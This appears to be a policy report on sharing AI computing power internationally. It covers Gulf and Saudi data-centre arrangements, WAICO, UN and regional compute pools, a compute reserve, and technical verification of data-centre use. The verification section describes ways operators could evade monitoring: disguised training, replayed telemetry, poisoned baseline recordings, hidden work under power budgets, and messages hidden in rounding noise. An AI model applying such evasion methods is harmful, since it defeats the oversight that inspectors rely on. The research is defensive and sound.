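Saudi Arabia wants to offer a similar service to companies as well as governments. Its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025 and took comments for a month. A "hub" would be a data centre, or a physically separate part of one, where foreign law governs the data. Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) describes the three kinds of hub, and Al Tamimi & Company's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025) gives the terms for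 ending each.

| | Private hub | Extended hub | Virtual hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | A foreign government | An approved company | A Saudi service provider |
| Users | That government only | The operator and its customers | The provider's customers |
| Governing law | The guest country's | The guest country's | That of the customer's home state, if Saudi Arabia has approved that state |
| Treaty with the foreign state | Required | Required | Not required |
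| Protection after termination | As the treaty provides | As the treaty provides | A transition of, for example, 120 days |

A private hub most resembles Estonia's data embassy, but its immunities would also cover staff. An extended hub would suit an American cloud company that wanted to serve its customers under American law. The company's activities outside the hub would still be subject to Saudi law unless it had an exemption.

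Virtual hubs are the most unusual part of the draft. If a French company rented space from a Saudi provider, French courts could order the provider to preserve or hand over the company's data. O'Connell (2025) explains in *KSA* that Saudi authorities would help enforce final orders but could intervene if the kingdom's vital interests were at stake. The Saudi Council of Ministers could also end any of the arrangements to protect national security or after a break in diplomatic relations. Within 120 days, a customer could easily copy its data and model weights out of a virtual hub, but it would have more trouble finding thousands of replacement chips.

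Saudi Arabia has not enacted the law, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*. Elsewhere in the Gulf, Bahrain already has a law that lets foreign states apply their own rules to designated cloud services. In January 2026, Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* reported that G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, was offering foreign governments digital embassies as a cheaper alternative to building at home.

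### The World Economic Forum's framework

Each of these arrangements has a different legal basis, which makes them hard to compare and slow to negotiate. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026), written with the consultancy Bain, offers governments a framework as a common starting point, covering political commitment, the legal agreement, data management, technical safeguards and daily operations. It is meant to supplement bilateral agreements, not replace them.

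The Forum sees digital embassies as a way to get computing power quickly where land, energy or money is short, and to pay for it as demand grows. Its advice goes well beyond the Estonian treaty:

- Governments should decide which classes of data may go abroad and under what conditions.
- Operators should log every request for access by the host state, and an independent body, such as a joint commission, should regularly review audits and operating data.
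- Guests should be free to encrypt their data without giving a key to an intermediary.
- Contracts should let guests move their data and work elsewhere, and operators should rehearse the move.
- Guests may need protection for a set period if a surge in the host's own demand threatens their access.

The Forum also recommends independent audits and, for sensitive work, AI safety evaluations. The treaty must provide for these explicitly, because Estonia's terms, if copied, would bar international inspectors as well as local police. A guest with enough chips could then train any model without inspection. Partners who want both immunity and inspection should grant immunity only if the guest consents to inspectors in advance.

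An EU gigafactory could contain a digital embassy, perhaps for a partner such as Japan or for a member state wanting stronger protection for its health records. But Estonia's immunity covers equipment that Estonia owns, and private consortia will own the gigafactories' chips. If a consortium went bankrupt, its creditors might claim the machines the guest country relied on. The agreement would need to protect rented equipment too, and to reconcile the guest's secrecy with the operator's duty to screen users.

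### The Abu Dhabi campus

The largest American AI project in the Gulf relies mainly on commercial contracts and government assurances. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a 5-gigawatt campus covering ten square miles in Abu Dhabi. G42 is building the campus and will operate it with several American companies. Its computing power is for the largest American cloud companies and other approved cloud providers, which could use it to serve nearly half the world's population with little delay.

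The $30 billion first phase includes Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that OpenAI and Oracle will operate. A company close to the host government builds and owns the site, while American companies control most of the computing. In November 2025 the Commerce Department also allowed G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each for their own use, subject to security and reporting requirements.

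The Commerce Department's announcement said that the UAE would take "stringent measures to prevent diversion" of the technology and that the two governments would strengthen checks on customers. Neither assurance specifies an auditor or a penalty. These omissions matter because American critics fear that China could reach the chips or data through the Gulf, as The Cipher Brief reported. DW cites an International Institute for Strategic Studies report that the UAE cut all its AI ties with China in 2023. That is some reassurance, but outsiders would need access to customer records to know whether it still holds.

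*UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that Khazna, G42's data centre company, had finished the first two buildings by 8 December 2026. They will provide 200 megawatts, and Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* says they are now entering commissioning, the testing stage before normal use. Two hundred megawatts is enough for about 100,000 H100s, which could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days if they averaged 40% of their top speed. The two buildings could hold twice as many chips as the Diffusion Rule's basic three-year cap for a country, which did not count trusted operators' chips.

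Later phases of the campus may be spread over several sites instead of following the original plan. Reuters reported in September that the UAE was preparing this change after Iranian attacks on the region. Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, notes that Reuters relied on six unnamed people and could not establish whether the UAE had approved the new plan. G42 said that construction was on schedule, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (2026).

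Saudi Arabia's plans are smaller but still large. Computer Weekly reported that Nvidia was to deliver several hundred thousand chips over five years, starting with 18,000. Elon Musk's xAI has announced a 500-megawatt site there.

### What the host still controls

*The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, published by Brookings (2026), identifies four main risks for the United States: theft of chips or model weights, the host country's legal powers, long-term dependence, and physical attack. The paper, which received funding from Google's charitable arm, is the start of a nine-month research project and does not yet estimate how likely each risk is.

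A treaty can limit the host's legal powers, as Estonia's does. It does less to reduce the partners' dependence on the host, which still controls the electricity and the land. At full size, the Abu Dhabi campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). If the grid ran short during a hot summer, the government would have to choose between supplying its residents and supplying foreign companies' customers. Partners could write an order of priority into the contract, but if the host broke it, an arbitration award two years later would not undo the interruption.

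Supporters reply that the host depends on its guests too. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil, War in the Gulf Significantly Raises* describes the prospect of unequal mutual dependence, in which the United States needs the Gulf to expand its computing capacity quickly and the Gulf needs American technology. The host has the advantage in a sudden crisis because it can cut the power within minutes, but a long dispute favors the United States, which can withhold the next generation of chips and do most of the damage over several years.

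Investment could tie a host country and its main tenant more closely. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reports that regional funds were discussing a share in a financing round of $20–30 billion. A host that owned part of its main tenant would lose money by shutting it down, but would also have another way to influence the company.

### Stored records and working models

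Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg holds backup copies of government databases, so if Luxembourg closed it, the originals would still be running in Estonia. A country that trains or runs its models abroad because it lacks computing capacity at home has no such fallback. It can keep a copy of the weights, but they are of little use without chips to run the model.

The Forum replies that newer kinds of digital embassy cover computing as well as storage. The Saudi draft law does, although nobody has yet used it for a large training run. Brookings suggests a more practical approach: deciding separately where to do each type of work. Running a model close to its users makes it respond faster, while a training run can take place almost anywhere. A country could therefore train its most sensitive models at home and rent foreign chips to serve customers. That would reduce its dependence on the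 host, but it would not prevent theft, because a model's weights must be stored where it runs. The country could limit the damage by sending abroad only models whose loss it could tolerate.

### Data centres as military targets

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Latitude Media's *Trump called renewables a security threat then put data centers* calls this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate as a target and showed its position beside Al Dhafra Air Base, where American aircraft are stationed. The Washington Post's *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war* reports that satellite images in July showed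 damage to two Amazon sites in Bahrain. Bahrain had promised to respect foreign law inside its data centres, but this did not protect them from attack.

Some analysts think the danger is manageable. Marks, in *What the Iran War Means for Gulf AI Ambitions*, argues that a data centre is no more vulnerable to missiles than an oil refinery, and that Gulf air defences performed well. For Marks, the practical question is whether governments extend those defences to data centres. The Middle East Institute's *The impact of the Iran war on the Gulf's grand AI plans* argues that the region's economic advantages are unchanged. Amazon and Microsoft have continued to expand in Saudi Arabia, which supports that view, though companies also find it hard to abandon projects after spending billions on them.

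The UAE is considering underground sites, blast-resistant concrete and its own air defences around the buildings. Semafor's *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* cites a bunker company's estimate of about $200 million for an underground shelter the size of an average data centre, excluding power, cooling and servers. If each shelter had the same capacity as one of the finished buildings, ten would be enough for 1 gigawatt and would cost about $2 billion, or about 7% of the first phase's budget. Brookings doubts that such measures can reliably withstand long attacks by cheap drones. An enemy could also attack the power supply rather than the bunker.

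Spreading the chips across many sites may protect them better, but it makes large training runs harder and gives inspectors more places to visit. The think tank AGSI proposes that Gulf states agree to back up one another's data centres. This would help with a local failure, but less in a war like the one in 2026, when Iran attacked several Gulf states at once.

The partners can also reduce the reasons for an attack. Iranian state media said that the Revolutionary Guards struck the Bahrain site in March because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Defense.info warns that mixing military and commercial work in one building endangers the commercial users. A host-country agreement could ban military work from the shared site and let inspectors check compliance, though an enemy might still attack.

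## International organisations and regional pools that widen access to computing power

Most governments can't afford digital embassies or gigafactories. For officials in Lusaka or Phnom Penh, getting any computing power at all is more urgent than setting rules for sharing it. China, the United Nations and several regional groups have therefore proposed starting with access.

### The countries without chips

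In an Oxford survey of cloud companies, Lehdonvirta and colleagues sorted countries into three groups. The "Compute North" had chips suited to training models, the "Compute South" had chips better suited to running them, and the "Compute Desert" had none for rent. A later Oxford count, published in the *New York Times* in June 2025, found AI data centres in 32 countries and none in more than 150 others.

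Computing power is even more concentrated in the largest machines. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UN's new scientific panel on AI. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China about 15%, and all other countries about 10%. In Epoch AI's broader count of chips delivered since 2022, those other countries had about 18%. The data differ, but together the two figures suggest that other countries are weakest in the big sites that train models.

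A country without chips can rent them abroad. Renting works well for a start-up in Nairobi that needs twenty chips for a month, but less well for a tax authority, because the provider could close its account. A July 2026 report from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that developing countries could continue to supply data, buy finished products and follow other countries' rules. The UN panel adds that, besides chips, countries need trained people and capable public agencies to influence how AI develops.

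There is also a political case for widening access, because governments that want computing power have little reason to sign an inspection treaty that offers them none. Before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

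Spreading computing power could also spread dangerous uses of it. The risk from training new models looks small, since a pool of 1,000 H100s would need most of a year to reach the EU's threshold. Retraining a published model to remove its safeguards takes far less computing power, so a shared pool would still have to screen its users, although someone it refused could do the retraining on a few rented chips elsewhere.

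### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed in 2025, is the newest body whose main purpose is access. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from a European standards office in China, lists eight more that joined soon afterwards. Of those 37 countries, 16 are in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe (Belarus, Serbia and Georgia). By November, the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). Neither the United States nor any EU member has joined.

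The agreement enters into force only after three ratifications. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported that China's legislature voted for the first ratification on 6 November.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, has gone through the agreement article by article. It creates a Council, where all members sit and take decisions, and a Secretariat to carry them out. The Council needs two-thirds of the members for a quorum. It is supposed to decide by consensus, and if that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can pass a decision. If all 38 countries ratified, the smallest quorum would be 26, and 18 votes would be enough:

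38 × 2/3 = 25.3, so 26 members must attend

26 × 2/3 = 17.3, so 18 must vote in favour

With only three members, two would make a quorum. Magliveras says that one vote could then carry a decision, but that could happen only if the other member abstained, since a two-thirds majority of two votes requires both. The broader worry is still sound, because the Council has yet to write its rules of procedure and financial regulations, and countries that ratify early, including China, could settle both before most signatories have a vote.

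Article 3 limits the organisation to civilian AI and lists its functions: matching supply with demand among members, building skills, aligning national strategies and technical standards, encouraging open-source development, and working with the UN and other bodies. As Magliveras describes them, none of these functions mentions computing power. The closest is the matching platform, where a Kenyan university looking for 500 chips might find a Chinese cloud company. But no listed function requires members to offer chips or sets a price for them.

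The same account mentions no inspections, licences or penalties. Magliveras thinks the organisation might one day issue binding principles without a new treaty, though a member that disliked them could leave with a year's notice. The signatories agreed to something closer to a forum with a budget than to the much stronger WAICO proposed earlier in a post on Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law. That version would have had authority to harmonise safety standards, monitor compliance and help transfer technology.

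WAICO's members will pay annual contributions based on their classes in the Universal Postal Union, which has ten classes and an extra one for the least developed countries. The Council may also accept money from companies, individuals and other organisations, provided it does not distort WAICO's purposes, and WAICO may earn revenue from joint projects. WAICO could therefore resell computing time or accept it as a gift. A cloud company that donated time would gain future customers, so the Council would need a rule on whether a country can move its work to another provider when the donation ends.

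### China's reasons and its critics

Xi Jinping opened the Shanghai conference with a speech that presented WAICO as an answer to "the call of the Global South". He warned of a "new historical injustice" if poorer countries fell behind. He also opposed stretching the idea of national security in AI, which seems to be a criticism of American export controls. BRICS Africa Channel's *2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference & High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (2026) reprints the speech.

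China's promises for the next five years were more modest. They include 5,000 places on training courses and seminars, a weather-warning system for 30 countries, and AI cooperation centres with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). The training places average seven or eight per country per year across about 130 developing countries. China promised no chips or computing time. Its own developers have trouble buying enough advanced chips, so skills and published models are easier for it to give away.

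At least one signatory, Cambodia, wants more than that. Its prime minister, Hun Manet, called for developing countries to have broader access to advanced models and computing power, according to Caixin Global's summary of the conference.

*China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), published by the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), collects the views of three sceptics. Michael Caster of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 sees WAICO as a parallel institution that will make state control of information look normal, partly by training officials and setting standards. Veronika Blablová of CEIAS thinks WAICO mostly groups together projects that China already runs with individual countries, and notes that little is known about its funding. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at Natixis, reads the Shanghai announcements as part of a plan to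 make Chinese open models the world's default, and doubts that the companies giving them away can make enough money to keep going.

Caster's and Blablová's views are more compatible than they first appear. Blablová expects Chinese norms to spread more through the models and infrastructure that countries install than through WAICO's documents. If so, a rival offer of computing time would limit China's influence more than objections to the organisation's charter would. Blablová also points out that American policy has made China look like the steadier partner, citing a brief period when foreigners' access to Anthropic's models required export licences.

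### What the United Nations has proposed

The UN's plans date from September 2024, when *治理人工智能，助力造福人类* (*Governing AI for Humanity*; United Nations, 2024), the final report of an expert advisory body, made two recommendations on access. A capacity development network would link training centres and give researchers and officials expertise, data and computing time. A global fund would collect money and gifts in kind, and pay for shared computing power so that developers in countries with too little of their own could train and adapt models.

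In July 2025, UN Secretary-General António Guterres issued a report on voluntary ways to finance AI capacity-building, *人工智能能力建设的创新自愿筹资备选方案* (2025). It warns that countries without deliberate help may become mere consumers of technology designed elsewhere. In February 2026, Guterres put the target for the fund at $3 billion.

Since then, the General Assembly has created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, but neither supplies computing power, and the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. In July 2026, nearly two years after the advisory report, Guterres said that more than 20 countries had joined the capacity-building network and that the UN would soon propose a specific fund, according to Caixin Global's summary.

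The target is serious money, though not by the standards of the industry. At the 2025 price of about $31,250 per H100, $3 billion would buy 96,000 chips, nearly the minimum for a large EU gigafactory after its expansion. It would leave nothing for the building, the electricity or the staff. A fund could make the money go further by renting. At an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour, $100 million a year would keep about 4,600 H100s busy:

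$100 million ÷ ($2.50 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 4,600

A fund that rents computing power depends on donors continuing to give. If they stop, a health ministry that has built a service on the fund's computing time would have to pay the rent itself. Multi-year pledges would suit users better than annual gifts.

The UN's AI for Good Global Commission first met on 8 July 2026. Its roughly 44 members include heads of government and executives from companies that own AI chips, such as Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Tanner and colleagues note that its stated priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. Places without reliable electricity or internet may need to invest in those before buying chips.

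### Regional pools outside Europe

EuroHPC has published voting rules and a system for allocating its members' computing time. Africa, South-East Asia and Latin America have networks of national machines and a few private ventures, but nothing comparable to EuroHPC for AI chips. No public document appears to give a regional body in these regions ownership of such chips or set out how governments would share them.

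**Africa.** South Africa's Centre for High Performance Computing has for years given parts of retired supercomputers, including one from Texas called Ranger, to universities in southern Africa. The universities run the machines and decide who uses them, while the centre helps train their staff. The project has built skills, but the hardware is far too old to train a modern language model. The newer chips belong to a private company, Cassava Technologies, which announced in 2025 that it would install 3,000 Nvidia chips in South Africa and eventually about 12,000 across five countries. Cassava sets the terms and charges customers for use. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African governments endorsed a proposal for a $60 billion AI fund, but their declaration does not oblige anyone to contribute.

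Computing centres in Latin America cooperate through the SCALAC network, which uses the academic internet links of RedCLARA, a non-profit association of national research networks. Each centre keeps its own machines and makes the final decisions about their use. The region's best-known joint AI project is Latam-GPT, a language model that Chile's national AI centre developed with institutions from other countries. The partners pooled texts and expertise more than hardware, and relied on Amazon's cloud for much of the computing. Countries can therefore build a model together without sharing a data centre, provided they can buy computing time or someone donates it.

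**South-East Asia.** ASEAN members have cooperated mainly on training and on linking national supercomputing centres, such as those in Singapore and Thailand. The American chip rule of November 2026 makes it harder to equip a jointly owned site there than one owned by an American company.

The lack of shared rules limits what countries can do with pooled computing power. Suppose the African Union's 55 members bought a site with 10,000 H100s, at about $5.7 million per country for the chips. Each country could have 182 chips all year, which is useful for running models and for university research. Alternatively, each could have the whole site for 6.6 days a year, enough for a training run of about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the chips averaged 40% of their top speed. Kenya, Tanzania, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo could combine their turns into 26.5 days and train a sizeable Swahili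 model, close to the European threshold. They could do so only if the founding rules let members save up, lend and combine their time, rather than giving each country a fixed number of chips.

### A fuel bank for computing time

Partners in any of these pools would still worry about being cut off from computing power. The IAEA keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium at the Ulba plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan, to address a similar fear among countries that buy their nuclear fuel abroad. It will sell the uranium to a country that has lost its supplier.

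The reserve took 13 years to set up. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, offered $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett if governments would add $100 million. The United States, the EU, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait, Norway and Kazakhstan did so, and the uranium arrived in late 2019. The reserve holds 90 tonnes, about enough to fill the core of one large reactor.

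A country can buy from the reserve if it meets three conditions:

- Exceptional circumstances have interrupted its supply, and it cannot get fuel from the market or from another government.
- The IAEA has found no diversion of its declared nuclear material, and the agency's board is not considering any safeguards problem there.
- It has a safeguards agreement that covers all its peaceful nuclear activities.

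The buyer pays the market price in advance, and the IAEA uses the money to refill the reserve. The agency's Director General applies conditions that members fixed beforehand, so that they would not vote on each request according to whether they liked the country. No country is known to have used the reserve so far, but it can still protect buyers, because a supplier gains less by threatening a customer who can buy elsewhere.

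A reserve of computing time could copy the uranium bank's fixed conditions and advance payment, but not its warehouse, because unused computing time can't be stored for decades as uranium can. The bank's $150 million, which should last at least 20 years, would buy about 4,800 H100s at the 2025 price, but they would be outdated long before then, perhaps without ever being used. A better reserve would have working data centres promise to interrupt less urgent jobs in an emergency, as cloud companies already do with customers who pay less for time that can be withdrawn. If the seven EU gigafactories each promised 2% of their capacity after expansion, the reserve would have at least 12,000 H100-equivalents.

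A computing reserve would also have to respond faster than a nuclear fuel reserve. A reactor typically goes a year or more between refuellings, so its owner has months to apply, while a hospital system that loses its cloud provider may have hours. Countries would so need to qualify in advance and keep an up-to-date copy of their software and model weights at the reserve site.

Neither uranium nor computing time is useful on its own. The IAEA's uranium is a gas compound that a specialist company has to turn into fuel rods for the buyer's type of reactor. Computing time likewise needs a model to run. If the United States cut off a country's access to a closed American model, a reserve of chips would not restore it, and the country would have to switch to an open model it had already tested.

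The condition about keeping the rules is harder to copy because the IAEA draws conclusions about a country's nuclear material every year, and no organisation does this for AI. Until one does, a reserve could judge countries only on their conduct as its customers, such as whether they had identified their users truthfully and kept to the agreed purposes. This would be a weaker incentive than the IAEA's condition, but the operator could check countries' conduct from its own records.

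Suppliers could still block the reserve. Kazakhstan is landlocked, so the IAEA signed transit agreements with Russia and China to ensure that fuel could leave. The equivalent for American chips would be a licence granted in advance for every country that qualified. For Kenya or Brazil, this would mostly guard against a future change in American policy, since the current rule on remote access does not target their companies. Russia and Iran, which have both joined WAICO, would almost certainly not get a licence. A reserve built on Chinese chips might serve them if China's export rules allowed it.

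Developing countries may also be suspicious. When the IAEA's board approved the fuel reserve in 2010, Argentina, Brazil and South Africa were among six members that abstained, amid fears that rich countries would later press buyers to give up enriching their own uranium. In response, the IAEA did not require buyers to promise to give up enrichment. A computing reserve should likewise leave its members free to build their own data centres. But a reserve of this kind only insures an existing service, which many members do not yet have, so a country in the Compute Desert needs a regular allocation of computing power first.

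## Can inspectors verify how a shared data centre is used?

An inspection agency, a host-country agreement that bans military work and a reserve of computing time all need someone other than the operator to know what the chips are doing. Supporters think outsiders can verify this without seeing any secrets. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, writes that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, call for a worldwide system for pausing large training runs. They argue that credible mechanisms for it exist, but admit that some, particularly those that need changes to the chips, are not ready to deploy.

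Technical limits give some reason to doubt that inspectors can verify how a shared data centre is used. According to *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026), outsiders cannot check a trained model by training it again, because a second run on clean machines would not produce an identical file. Secure hardware that could verify the original run does not yet exist at the scale of the largest training runs.

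People who disagree about whether inspectors can verify how a data centre is used are often talking about different claims. An inspector may want to confirm where the chips are, how many there are, what kind of work they are doing, or which model they are training or running. Inspectors can feasibly confirm the location and number of chips at a declared site. In a laboratory, researchers can tell whether a single chip is training a model or doing other work. Confirming which model a whole site trained is still mostly a research problem.

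### Twenty mechanisms and their readiness

In April 2026, Ansari sorted 20 hardware mechanisms by purpose and readiness. Seven of them monitor chips, six verify claims about chips, and seven enforce rules. Some mechanisms have an easy version and a hard version, so they get two readiness grades.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Operators' billing records, power readings for a whole site, physical inspection, export controls |
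| Near term | Location checks by signal delay, chip registries, identity checks on customers |
| Needs research and development | Counters inside chips, proof of how a developer trained a model, off-switches |
| Speculative | Training runs that cannot start until several governments have signed |

Ansari's main finding is that the tools a treaty would need most are the least mature. According to an estimate in the survey, chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the more secure hardware, and it would take another four years for enough chips to have it. The first EU gigafactories should open in the second half of 2028, so their first chips will probably lack this hardware, and inspectors there will need equipment outside the chip.

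Ansari also argues against waiting for tamper-proof hardware. A company that wants to evade a licence will mostly attack the software, and existing security features can deal with much of that. A government laboratory can cut a chip open and rewire it, but could hardly do this to thousands of chips. Tampering only needs to leave traces that inspectors can find later, as with a broken IAEA seal. The greater danger from a government is a backdoor added during design or manufacture, because every chip in the production run would then contain it.

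### Where the chips are and how many there are

A location check uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge that it can answer only by using a secret key stored inside it, and times the reply. A signal travels at most 300 km in a millisecond, so a round trip of 2 milliseconds or less means the chip is no more than 300 km away. The operator can delay the reply but cannot make it arrive early. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. H100s already contain security hardware that could run the check.

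*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes these delay checks as new but not invasive, and remote video inspection as better established but fairly invasive while inspectors set it up. A shared site could use both. The delay check would show within hours that a chip had left for another continent, but it would miss a chip moved across town, which a camera or a count might catch.

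Counting declared chips is easier than showing that there are no others. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) distinguishes "completeness", meaning that inspectors know about every chip, from "correctness", meaning that the known chips are used as their owner declared.

Accounting for every AI chip is harder when sites are small. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use Epoch AI's figures in *How to Catch a GPU* to show that public information links 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They think researchers could trace much of the remainder, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Satellite images help researchers find large sites, which have rows of cooling towers that look out of proportion to the building. One image classifier they cite found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts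 (roughly 10,000 H100s), but missed every smaller one. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same cooling equipment as a hospital, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

Parshall is more optimistic, at least about the United States. Sixteen H100s and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American households. Few businesses use power that steadily. In one sample of 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six had a comparably flat load. A cluster with its own meter would therefore stand out. If it sat behind a larger company's meter, inspectors would have to visit possible hosts. Parshall estimates that in many scenarios the number of visits would be similar to the roughly 30,000 workplace safety inspections the United States carries out each year.

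This kind of search has a precedent. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year, at sites that Parshall estimates drew 20–40 kilowatts each. The power company compared what its lines delivered with what customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

The two papers differ mostly on who cooperates. A foreign government can use satellites without permission, but it needs the host state to hand over grid data, and that state may be the one it suspects. Grid data would be better suited to a region whose members already share an electricity market than to the United States and China.

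### Training or some other work

Training produces a recognisable pattern of brief, recurring dips in a chip's power draw. The dips occur when the weights are updated, because this step depends mainly on memory speed and draws less power than the others. A chip that only runs a finished model has no such dips.

Ansari wrote in April that nobody had systematically tested whether methods for detecting AI training still work when an operator tries to fool them. Three teams published such tests within the next seven months.

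*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a detector that identifies training from readings chips already report, such as power and temperature. It was about 98% accurate across nine types of chip, but it caught only 43% of training under the most effective disguise. The readings also pass through software that the operator controls, so a dishonest operator could replay old ones.

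Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, moved the sensor outside the chip by clamping a probe around the power cable of an Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their detector distinguished between training a model, running a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. They then disguised training in four ways. For three of the disguises, the detector caught at least 99% of the disguised training, even when its training data contained no examples of that disguise. The fourth mixed small partial updates into ordinary use of a model, and detection fell to between 48% and 88%, depending on the model. Adding a rule that checks for a dip in power raised detection to at least 98%.

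The four methods of disguise also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a 30-day run would take between 42 and 98 days. An operator racing a competitor might not accept that delay.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a detector trained only on the operator's declared work. It raised an alarm at anything else, so inspectors did not have to guess how somebody might cheat. In a test on one H200 GPU, it caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden in declared work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

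The detector's weak point is the recording of honest work it learns from. If inspectors leave out something the operator legitimately does, the alarm will sound almost constantly and they will soon notice the mistake. But an operator who secretly trains a model during the recording can cause the detector to treat training as normal and raise no alarm. About a minute and a half of training in a half-hour recording was enough to hide one form of disguised training completely. Kimpson compares this with checking nuclear warheads against a reference warhead, where the hard part is showing that the reference is genuine.

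These results may not hold for a whole data centre, because Kimpson used a very small model on one chip. At one false alarm every 8.8 hours, a site with 10,000 chips and a probe on each would have more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. The observed rate is based on a single alarm, so the true rate could be quite different, but inspectors would clearly have to combine signals from many chips. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) explores one way to do this, with a single meter for the whole site, but so far only on simulated power data.

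### How much work a power meter can miss

Inspectors can use a power meter to detect the rhythm of training, but total electricity use is a poor guide to the total amount of computing, as Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) show in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*.

Electricity use is an imprecise measure of how much computing a data centre does, because some operations use more energy than others. On an Nvidia A100, an older chip, the energy per operation varied twofold depending on the numbers being multiplied and where the chip stored them, even when the number format stayed the same. An operator could run its declared work with as little energy as possible and use the electricity it saved for undeclared work.

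| What inspectors have | Hidden work they cannot rule out, as a share of the machine's capacity |
|---|---|
| Power readings and the declared number format | 116% |
| The above, and they re-run the declared work themselves | 34% |
| Every further restriction the paper considers | 5.9% |

The first figure can exceed 100% because hidden work could use a faster number format than the declared work. These are worst cases, but in one experiment the researchers hid work equivalent to 41% of the chip's capacity without using more total energy than a run with only the declared work.

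At a gigafactory with 40,000 H100s, even 5.9% would equal 2,360 chips running at top speed, enough to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 49 days. Inspectors can therefore use a power meter as an alarm, but they cannot rely on it to account for how much computing the site has done.

Billing records give a simpler limit on how much training an individual customer could have done. One H100 at top speed would need about 2.8 million hours to reach the EU's threshold. A customer who has used fewer chip-hours cannot have trained a model above the threshold at that site, whatever the jobs were. Eight-bit arithmetic can double a chip's speed, so a cautious operator would halve the figure to 1.4 million. Ansari describes a similar proposal, in which the operator adds up each customer's chip-hours and issues warnings at set fractions of the threshold, without looking at the customer's code or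 data.

### Which model is running

Inspectors can check which model a site is running by repeating some of its work. The operator records each request, the answer and the model version. Inspectors then rerun a random sample of the requests on the recorded model version. If the operator had secretly used another model, the answers would not match.

Until recently, an inspector who reran an operator's computation could expect only an approximate match. A computer rounds off after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. A cheating operator could dismiss small differences as noise or hide messages in them. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that most of this noise is predictable. With the same type of chip, software and batch size (the number of requests the chip handles together), results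 matched to the last bit, except in a few older software routines. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduced the exact results of four types of Nvidia chip on an ordinary processor, so inspectors may not need the same hardware as the operator.

Inspectors also need to know that the records are complete. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device for every cable that connects a cluster to the outside world. The device would compute a hash of the traffic, a short code that does not reveal the data but changes if anyone alters it. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, and the operator would store the traffic. Later, inspectors would pick hashes at random, and a separate secure facility would re-run the corresponding computations without showing them the contents.

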